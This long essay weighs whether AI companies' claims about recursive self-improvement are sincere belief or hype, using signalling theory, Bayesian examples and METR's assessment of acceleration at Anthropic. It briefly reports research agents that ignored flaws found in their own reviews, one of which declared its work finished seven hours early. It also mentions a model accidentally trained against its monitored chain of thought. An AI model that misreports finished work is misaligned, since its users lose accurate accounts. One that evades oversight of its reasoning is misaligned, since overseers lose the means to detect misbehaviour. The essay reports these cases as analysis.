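Matthew Barnett's objection about computing power and data would apply even if Anthropic's figures were perfect. By Amdahl's law, writing code faster speeds up research only slightly if most of the time goes on running experiments. A thousand agents proposing experiments would still have to wait for the same chips. The companies' best reply is that AI can also make experiments need less computing power, which is why Anthropic told investors so much about compute multipliers.

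Data is another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says optimists expect AI to automate its own software research first, then move into other areas by learning mostly from synthetic (AI-generated) data. They think the first step will be relatively easy, partly because synthetic data is easiest to produce for software. A computer can write a program and check that it runs, but it can't test a drug that way. The data bottleneck is therefore a better argument against AI transforming the whole economy within months than against AI automating AI research.

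In March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had already written in *Lossy self-improvement* that he thought self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. He still expected a year or more of rapid progress, and said coding assistants were abruptly changing engineering and research jobs. So one can think the companies exaggerated without thinking their products are bad.

That summer, researchers from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions tested whether agents could handle open-ended AI research, as R&D World reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to chips and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two results as they would for a conference.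 They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both rejections.

The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at choosing which hypothesis to pursue and at abandoning an approach that had failed. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly carried on without addressing them. One agent declared its project finished seven hours early, and neither had spent half its budget.

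Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers were comparing the agents' work with their own. The test also used publicly available models, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that the companies have stronger models they haven't released. But nobody gave these agents a scoring rule to optimise, so this was a fairer test of the third stage than the June essay's best example, in which people had written one.

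Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026) covered the experiment on 13 August. MIT Technology Review followed five days later with *AI’s recursive self-improvement might not come so quickly after all*, which called self-improving AI the industry's "boldest promise". The magazine granted at the outset that language models could already write code, generate training data and optimise the chips they run on. By then the dispute was mostly about the step from those abilities to a closed loop of self-improvement.

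All these criticisms came before 5 November 2026, when METR published its estimate that AI was contributing greatly to faster progress at Anthropic. The estimate helps answer the complaint about the missing breakdown, but does much less to answer doubts about the fourth stage. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) renewed those doubts twelve days later in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Like some earlier sceptics, he doubted that skill at tasks with checkable answers would carry over to the rest of research.

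Salvaggio also asked what the "self" in self-improvement is. A group of agents usually consists of many copies of one model, so he expects them to converge on the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The comparison holds for agents that only talk to each other. Agents that run experiments also get results from outside the group, which can differ from what they predicted, although the agents in the summer's test made poor use of such results.

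The same month, Ramez Naam used data from inside the companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate had grown far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts implied. He used little data from Anthropic because it hadn't published the same detail. If Naam is right, OpenAI's own records are among the better evidence that people have exaggerated, though he mainly criticized outside forecasts and benchmarks.

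### How a warning can promote

Sceptics saw Anthropic's essay as part of a pattern, even though it was a warning and people don't usually advertise a product by saying it may get out of control. Two months earlier, according to Scientific American, Anthropic had declined to release Mythos publicly, saying it was too good at finding software flaws. David Sacks summed up Anthropic's position as wanting the government "to save us from... you", in a post quoted by Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*.

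Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described how this can work in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology and presents them as dangers. Someone who warns that targeted advertising can control people's minds, for instance, has accepted the claims of the people selling it. The promoter and the critic disagree about whether the technology is good, but the audience hears both of them say that it is astonishingly powerful.

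Vinsel was writing about critics outside the companies, such as academics and journalists. Applying his idea to Anthropic stretches it, because Anthropic makes both the promise and the warning. But the effect on public debate could be the same. If Anthropic says that AI may soon build its own successors and that society isn't ready, reporters and legislators will ask how society should prepare, and may never ask whether the first claim is true.

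This argument can be taken too far. If boasts and warnings both count as promotion, nothing a company says could count against the charge of hype. Even a company that had found a real danger would have to describe a powerful technology to warn about it. The idea of criti-hype explains how a warning can mislead people, but finding out whether one did requires checking the evidence.

Sociologists have also studied how promises can help bring about what they promise. In the 1990s Harro van Lente and Arie Rip helped found what became the sociology of expectations. A promise attracts attention and money. The money pays for people and equipment, and those who accept it have to deliver. Rivals join in because they can't risk being left out. Moore's law, a standard example, began as an observation and forecast about how many components would fit on a chip. Chipmakers then planned their investments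 to keep up with it, which helped keep it true.

RSI has begun to attract resources in this way. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes a new class of company that is gathering capital and talent on the bet that a closed loop is the fastest route to superintelligence. It also reports that four leading figures in computing left Google in August to automate the scientific method. Pachocki's belief that OpenAI must pursue RSI to remain at the frontier fits the same pattern. Each company can sincerely feel forced to match the others' promises, so the promises can grow without anyone intending to exaggerate.

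A claim can be hype when a company makes it and still come true later, partly because people believed it. Belief only helps in this way when money can remove the obstacles. Investors drawn by a famous promise will pay for more chips and more researchers, but their money won't make good ideas easier to recognise.

### Caveats and low forecasts

The companies published reasons to doubt them, including the many caveats in Anthropic's June essay, and this is the simplest reply to the charge of hype. But the caveats got less attention than the warning. On 5 June an investment blog reprinted Anthropic's opening, including "We are not there yet", under the headline *Anthropic Warns Fully Recursive AI Is Coming Faster Than Expected* (2026), which goes on to say that humans may lose control. In November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch story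 whose headline said Anthropic was warning that it was "very close to RSI capability". Headline writers are responsible for some of the hype. But Anthropic has enough experience with the press to know which sentence they will choose, and a caveat does a company little harm if few people read it.

Ethan Mollick saw marketing and sincere belief in the June essay, but also "a bit of navel-gazing". People who spend all day watching AI transform their own jobs may generalise too readily from software companies to everything else. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, a magazine article from the same month, pointed out that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but said Anthropic's leaders, who had worried about out-of-control AI for years, "seem sincere".

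The other reply is that some cautious forecasts turned out too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, who adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's November estimate was a factor of about 2. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's findings changed the minds of experts who had thought RSI was further off.

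These misses don't refute Riedl or Marcus, who had given no figure for the speed-up. Greenblatt's forecast isn't clearly wrong, since METR's range of uncertainty starts at 1.3, the top of his range. But anyone who dismissed the June essay as only a story about coding should take the misses seriously, because the companies' general claim that AI was speeding up their research was more accurate than several well-informed outsiders' guesses.

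According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Anthropic therefore did not exaggerate at every opportunity. However, the risk report dealt with whether Anthropic had reached a threshold that would require it to take further precautions, which gave it a reason to make the acceleration look small that it did not have in an essay for the public.

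## What each explanation predicts

Someone who trusts Anthropic can read the understatement in its August risk report as modesty, and someone who doesn't can read it as a way to avoid extra precautions. Both can keep interpreting evidence this way indefinitely unless they work out beforehand what each explanation predicts and what would count against it. Economists have useful tools for this because employers, lenders and investors regularly have to decide how far to believe people who want something from them.

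### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a worker, Sally, applying to a company that has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

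If investors pay more for a company that is close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), a company raising money has an incentive to make them think it is close, whether or not it is. The incentive is less obvious with legislators. A company that privately thought RSI was decades away would gain little by alarming them, unless it wanted rules that held back its competitors.

Thomas Schelling had noticed by 1960 that talk works very differently when interests coincide than when they conflict, according to the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024). *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case in between, where a speaker wants to exaggerate by a limited amount. It finds that the speaker can still communicate credibly, but only in vague terms.

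As an invented example, suppose a company privately knows how close it is to RSI on a scale from 0 to 100. Investors consider every value equally likely, and the company wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the true one. If investors believed exact figures, a company at 40 would say 50. Investors would learn to subtract 10, so the company would say 60, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

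Investors can, however, believe a company that says only whether it is "below 30" or "above 30". If they hear "below 30", they assume 15, the middle of that range, and if they hear "above 30", they assume 65. A company at 20 wants them to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully gives the lower range. A company at 50 wants them to believe 60, so it truthfully gives the higher one. A company at exactly 30 doesn't care which message it sends, because it wants them to believe 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, investors should ignore even these two messages.

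A company that uses a phrase like "early signs" of RSI isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. Even an honest company may be unable to convey anything more precise if its audience suspects it of mild exaggeration. But listeners learn very little from such a phrase, just as "above 30" could describe a company at 31 or one at 100.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory implies. They suggest that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?"

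Penalties for lying make talk more informative. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and disclosures that speakers can withhold but not falsify at the other. Securities filings fall between the two, because a company can choose optimistic wording but investors can sue over a false statement. If a company makes a bold claim in an essay but leaves it out of a filing, the omission is only weak grounds for suspicion, because cautious lawyers also remove true claims.

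A public statement also reaches audiences who want different things. A claim that excites investors may alarm regulators, which ought to discourage exaggeration. The forum post *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of avoiding this problem with vague language that pleases opposing audiences while committing the companies to nothing. If that's right, the companies should be most specific when only one audience is listening.

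### When an action is informative

An expensive action isn't always good evidence, even though people usually trust actions more than words. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why with a model of education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for the less productive workers and half that for the more productive ones. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't get the education, because it would take effort worth 1.5 to raise their pay by 1. More productive workers do, because it takes them effort worth only 0.75, so the employer can identify them by their education.

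Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two kinds of worker. If the employer asked for less than 1, everyone would get the education, so the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. The same would be true if education were equally burdensome for both kinds, however great the burden.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that delays a model for safety testing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the delay costs $2 billion in sales. A company that fears the model values the testing at $1.5 billion, while one that doesn't fear it values the testing at nothing. Either company would also benefit from looking responsible. If that reputation is worth $1 billion, only the company that fears its model delays, so outsiders can infer the fear from the delay. If the reputation is worth $3 billion, both companies delay and outsiders can't tell which one is afraid.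 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, so a reputation that lifted the price by 2.5% would have been worth about $2 billion.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a version of this problem for governments, which is how the United States could convince rival countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government might act restrained for years if it expected an enormous advantage at the end. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and because existing leaders may want different things once they have more power. Both problems apply to companies. Amodei could make a sincere promise in 2026 that he or his board no longer wants to keep in 2028.

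CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal in a 2023 brief on AI. A company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or pay up front for, say, a testing facility. It can take on continuing costs, such as regular verification of its systems. Or it can pay now for something that may recoup its cost later, such as research that makes models easier to interpret.

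Altman's deadlines for automated research are of the first kind, since missing them would embarrass OpenAI. But he limited the embarrassment in advance by saying "We may totally fail at this goal", a remark Jang quotes in *Underdetermination at the frontier*. Another forum post, *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, objects that Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the conditions that trigger its Responsible Scaling Policy. This makes the policy a weaker commitment than it would be if someone else judged.

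The loss that matters is the one the company expected when it made the choice. In *Dario's weird race to the top* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau recalls that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 felt like theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei says Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by holding back Claude before ChatGPT came out. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become.

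### Predictions that could fail

The table gives what one should find if each explanation were the main reason for the companies' statements.

| Explanation | Accuracy under outside checks | Consistency across audiences | Timing | Differences between companies | Costs accepted | Response to contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Claims err in both directions, not only upwards | Private memos give the same forecasts as public essays | Claims follow technical results, even when the company has nothing to sell | Companies with stronger internal results make stronger claims | Leaders give up money or a lead without expecting to get it back | The company publishes it and changes its forecast |
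| Competition for capital and talent | Errors make the company look further ahead of its rivals | Investors and recruits hear the boldest version | Claims cluster before funding rounds and hiring drives | Companies that need outside money claim more than those, such as Google, that can pay from profits | Each sacrifice is smaller than what investors are likely to pay for it | The company discloses it only when it has to |
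| Government favour | Errors support whatever the company is requesting | Officials hear more about RSI than investors do | Claims come just before bills, executive orders and contracts | Companies with the most to gain from a policy talk about RSI most | The company accepts only rules that hurt its rivals more | The company keeps the request and finds another reason for it |
| Hype | Measurements fall well short of the claims | Claims shrink where false statements carry penalties | Claims grow faster than measured progress | The boldest claims come from companies with the least to show | Budgets assume slower progress than the speeches do | The company redefines the claim or moves the date without saying so |

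More than one explanation can be right, so a single failed prediction doesn't rule an explanation out. How useful each column is depends on the explanation being tested. Accuracy matters most for hype, because that charge becomes hard to sustain if outside measurements keep matching the claims, whatever the speaker's motives. Inaccurate claims don't rule out belief, since sincere people are often wrong, but sincere mistakes shouldn't all be profitable for the developer.

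The measurement also has to test the company's claim. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop with researchers from inside and outside the frontier companies. It found from private conversations that heavy use of AI in research is "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". One highly successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These accounts confirm that AI assists research, but not that it will soon do research alone.

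Marketing alone doesn't easily explain the differences between companies. The essay *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat any new model announcement as advertising. A commenter replied that this doesn't predict the differences in how AI companies approach releases. That objection is good if the companies have similar incentives, but their incentives differ somewhat. Google has profits from other products to spend, and a company that sells mainly to businesses may find caution more profitable than one that sells to consumers would. The fairest comparison is probably between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rely on outside capital.

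The same commenter pointed out that Anthropic had admitted errors that outsiders would have struggled to find, including accidentally training a model against its own chain of thought, the written reasoning that researchers read for signs of misbehaviour. Such admissions are useful evidence that the company will disclose information that may harm it, because it could easily have stayed silent. They are less useful if the company expects people to reward its candour.

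### How people explain away bad news

*Against credulous AI hype* includes a small example of a company responding to contrary evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 did significantly worse than its predecessor on MRCR, which tests how well a model handles very long texts that contain misleading distractions. Anthropic published the result, saying it had kept the test in its report "for scientific honesty". It also said it was phasing the test out because people don't use long texts that way. A believer should publish bad news and take it seriously. Anthropic did publish it, but whether it took the result seriously depends on whether it was right about the test.

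CSET's workshop participants found this problem throughout the debate about automated research. Someone who expects slow progress may point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, but someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that it will soon improve. When a company automates more of its research, the sceptic can say those parts were unusually easy. CSET concludes that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance.

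Jang compares this with two episodes in astronomy. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off the path Newton's laws predicted. He was right, and the planet was Neptune. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Le Verrier was presumably sincere both times, so rescuing a theory from awkward evidence is only weak evidence that someone doesn't believe it.

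Forecasts with dates are harder to reinterpret later. In an essay from early 2026 that Jang quotes, Amodei wrote that the point at which AI autonomously builds its successor was "maybe only 1-2 years away". If that hasn't happened by early 2028, it will be informative to see whether he admits it or says he meant something else. Hassabis was more cautious at the World Economic Forum, saying it "remains to be seen" whether the loop can close without a human. His statement may well be more accurate, but no result could prove it wrong.

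### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, can combine several pieces of evidence and is simplest to use with odds. One starts with the odds that a speaker believes a claim, then multiplies them by how much more likely each observation is from a believer than from a non-believer. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose we start at even odds that a company's leaders believe RSI is close. The company then lets outside evaluators examine its work. Perhaps 30% of believing companies would do that, but only 10% of non-believing ones, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. The company also issues a warning shortly before selling shares. Suppose half of believing companies would do so, compared with 70% of the others. This lowers the odds slightly:

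1/1 × 0.3/0.1 × 0.5/0.7 = 15/7

Odds of 15 to 7 equal a probability of about 68%. The warning is only weak evidence against belief, because believers also need money and must disclose risks before selling shares.

| What changes | Probability of belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The starting probability is 20% instead of 50% | 35% |
| The starting probability is 80% | 90% |
| 20% of non-believers would admit evaluators, not 10% | 52% |
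| 20% of believers would issue the warning before a sale, not 50% | 46% |

Two people can accept the same numbers about the evidence and still end up at 35% and 90% because they began with different probabilities. Zvi wrote that METR's November report on Anthropic changed his views only slightly, because he had already made the big changes. The same arithmetic applies to his question, which was how fast AI was improving rather than who was sincere.

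The terms on which a company admits evaluators also matter. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data, but one of its cofounders, Sam McCandlish, wrote, "We redacted a lot" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company that can keep findings out of the published report risks less by admitting evaluators, so more non-believers would be willing to do it, as in the fourth row of the table.

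Multiplying also assumes that the observations are independent. Suppose instead that non-believers who admit evaluators mostly do so to publicize a share sale, so 90% of them also time a warning to the sale. The second factor is then 0.5/0.9, and the probability of belief falls from 68% to 62.5%. Counting repeated warnings separately can cause a larger error. If a company issued ten such warnings and each counted separately, the probability would fall to about 9%. But all ten might come from a single decision to talk about RSI more often, in which case they should count as roughly one.

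### Why racing ahead tells us so little

The companies' most conspicuous behaviour is that they keep building more powerful models as fast as they can. Like fundraising, this is weak evidence of whether they believe their own warnings, because believers who fear a less careful rival would race as readily as people who only want to get rich. If nine out of ten believers would race, and nine out of ten non-believers, the factor is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds don't change. Critics nonetheless often treat racing as proof that the warnings are insincere.

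Bau calls the believers' argument for racing "convenient", and it is, because it lets a company do what its investors want anyway. But we can't tell from that whether the argument is correct.

Model releases have the same problem. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* discusses the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and then fight a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. It finds these actions quite understandable, and only Anthropic's justification for them unusual. If most companies would have done the same for ordinary commercial reasons, the release is little help in deciding whether Anthropic believes that justification.

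Better evidence comes from situations in which the two motives would lead to different behavior. Someone racing only to keep out a reckless rival should care less about winning when the likely winner is careful. They should be willing to give competitors their best safety methods, and to give up some of their lead to make the technology safer. They should also want binding limits that apply to their own company when it is ahead. Someone racing for money would do these things only when they helped the business or did it little harm.

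### Beliefs that pay

In the Bayesian example, a company's leaders either believe the claim or don't, and money affects only what they say. Psychologists have good reason to think that money and ambition also affect what people believe.

Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be reasonable, so they look for supporting evidence and accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference between heavy and light consumers among men, to whom the claimed risk did not apply.

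Wishes should therefore affect people's beliefs most where the evidence is ambiguous. An OpenAI engineer would find it hard to persuade himself that Codex could write software if it couldn't. Whether its successors will learn to choose good research questions is much less certain, so he can more easily believe the answer that makes his work important and his shares valuable. Sceptics also have a stake in the answer. A professor who has said for a decade that language models are a dead end has a reputation to protect.

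In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs a little like possessions. People get comfort and motivation from their beliefs, but make bad decisions when those beliefs are wrong. On this account, people whose mistakes change nothing lose the least by deceiving themselves. One of Anthropic's 5,300 employees could overestimate the speed of progress for years without harming the company. Amodei has a much stronger reason to estimate it accurately, because he has to decide how many billions of dollars of computing power to buy.

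William von Hippel and Robert Trivers suggested in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to remember what is true while saying something else, and may give himself away by seeming nervous. Someone who believes his own exaggeration avoids both problems, and other people may be more forgiving if they discover that it was false. The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test. But even without the theory, convinced founders will raise more money if investors prefer founders who sound convinced.

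A chief executive who has talked himself into expecting RSI because the belief is useful will make the same sacrifices as one who worked it out from good evidence. When incentives shape beliefs in this way, sincerity is weaker evidence that RSI is close. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that leaders would have a 90% chance of believing RSI was close if it was, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Learning that they are sincere would then raise the probability that it is close from 50% to about 82%. If incentives pushed the 20% up to 60%, learning this would raise the probability only from 50% to 60%.

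The distinction between sincerity and hype still holds, as long as they aren't treated as opposites. If everyone at a company believes its claims, that is a good defense against an accusation of lying, but the claims can still be exaggerated.

It still matters whether the exaggerators are lying, because liars and sincere believers behave differently. A liar will probably drop a claim when it stops benefiting them, while a believer may hold on to it even when it greatly harms them. Penalties for knowingly false statements should deter liars but do very little about honest self-deception, while outside measurement is useful against both.

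One can test for motivated belief by comparing people who have seen the same evidence but have different stakes in the answer. Frontier company staff and academics are a poor comparison because they differ in both the evidence they have seen and what they own. It would be better to compare current staff with former employees who have sold their shares, or with outside evaluators who have access to internal data. If these people have seen the same evidence as current staff and make similar forecasts, the staff's beliefs are probably not due to their shares.

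## Whether the claims stood up to measurement

In the autumn of 2026 METR came close to making that comparison between company staff and outsiders who have seen the same data. Its evaluators spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records, without payment from the company, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish has a financial stake in Anthropic's success and METR's staff presumably don't, so their agreement makes it less likely that he believes in the speed-up only because he has money at stake.

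METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving while people still ran the research. These measurements provide much less evidence about whether AI will soon build its successors without people.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, contains an acceleration threshold. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it makes two years' worth of progress in AI capabilities in one year and AI is substantially responsible for the faster pace. Doubling the pace just by buying chips faster would not count, because AI would not be the cause. Doubling staff productivity would not be enough either, because progress doesn't depend only on staff.

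A rough model shows how far short that company would fall. Suppose, as Tom Davidson guessed in 2023, that half of AI progress comes from additional computing power and half from better software, and that the first half continues at its old rate. Suppose also that software progress rises only with the square root of staff productivity, since researchers still have to wait for experiments and good ideas get harder to find. The overall pace, compared with the old one, is then:

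pace = ½ + ½ × √(staff productivity)

| Staff productivity with AI | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

The square root is an assumption, and a pessimistic one for some kinds of work. But even if software progress rose in full proportion to productivity, doubling staff productivity would raise the overall pace by only 50%, and productivity would have to triple for the pace to double.

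Crossing the threshold would not amount to recursive self-improvement (RSI) either, because a company could do it with people choosing every project and checking every result.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Passages quoted by Zvi list the data METR could use, including test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, the computing power it used, and what it spent on running AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered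 too sensitive.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The models therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
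|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR made other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of analysis method, and the second row is a warning that this choice matters. At 1.1 times, Anthropic would have gained only about five extra weeks of progress in a year, too little to call dramatic. Someone who wanted a small number could find a method that gives one, though most of METR's alternatives could still lie close to 1.9.

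The 1.4 figure is also hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are the ones to distrust. These explanations have nearly opposite implications for how far to trust the 1.9 figure.

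METR had an advantage over other outsiders partly because it could include models nobody else had tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known in the assessment as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added data from unreleased models.

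The unreleased models also suggest a faster pace rather than a single jump. Zvi points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's capabilities jumped with Mythos and then kept improving at the old rate. Such a jump would raise the average for the year without making the next year any faster. The unreleased models' scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation, but there are only a few of them and they come from Anthropic.

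### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration at the time of its report was due to AI, and calls this guess very uncertain. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI accounted for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. Critics of Anthropic's June essay had asked for this breakdown, but it is a judgement by people who saw the data, and readers can't reproduce it.

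METR is more confident that extra computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic kept adding it but no faster than before. Growth in computing power was the most obvious alternative explanation.

The arrival of reasoning models is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of it in three. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. Anthropic was already selling reasoning models before October 2025, so their arrival can't easily explain a change of pace at that date. It could explain why the earlier period looks slow, because that period began in March 2024, when Anthropic had not yet released any. METR lists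 an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% figure therefore describes October 2026 better than the whole year, and AI's share of the year's extra progress may have been lower. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends partly on how one reads "substantially". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the investigation as her colleagues' work, compared their report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have "already been crossed". On a stricter reading, 1.9 falls short of 2, but the evidence isn't nearly precise enough to distinguish between them.

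The index has its own weakness because it mostly measures tasks with checkable answers. If AI helps most with those tasks, and developers train their models most on them, the index's growth rate could double while progress on everything else sped up much less. METR restricts its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason. It also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and cases where the index grew more slowly than AI's effects on the world.

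### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say which of its findings depended on the missing material, but it couldn't overrule Anthropic. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

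Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is possible, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR's team also disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project came to think the pace had about doubled. The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they aren't a reason to revise it upwards.

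Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is consistent with its claims, because a speed-up that reflected only staff enthusiasm and a generous definition would involve no secret to protect. But every company has commercial secrets, so one with a modest speed-up might have removed just as much.

The arrangement has other limits. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration spent a lot of time collecting data for METR, doing analysis and commenting on its work. Their help must have prevented mistakes, but it also made METR depend on employees of the company it was assessing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports a more general worry among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Under a separate arrangement announced in October,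 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems. Under its terms, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

METR's record makes flattery unlikely. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and explained in the report that one would be surprising because new ideas become harder to find and much of AI progress depends on computing power. To double its pace, a company would need to increase something else dramatically. METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on the same subject six months earlier.

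### What staff said about their own speed

That criticism concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, one of a series on the dangers of its models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording was a problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't do research in the most important fields.

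METR had particular reason to distrust surveys of this kind. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, though it is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, because the tools have improved enormously since then.

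By October 2026, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's improvement is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

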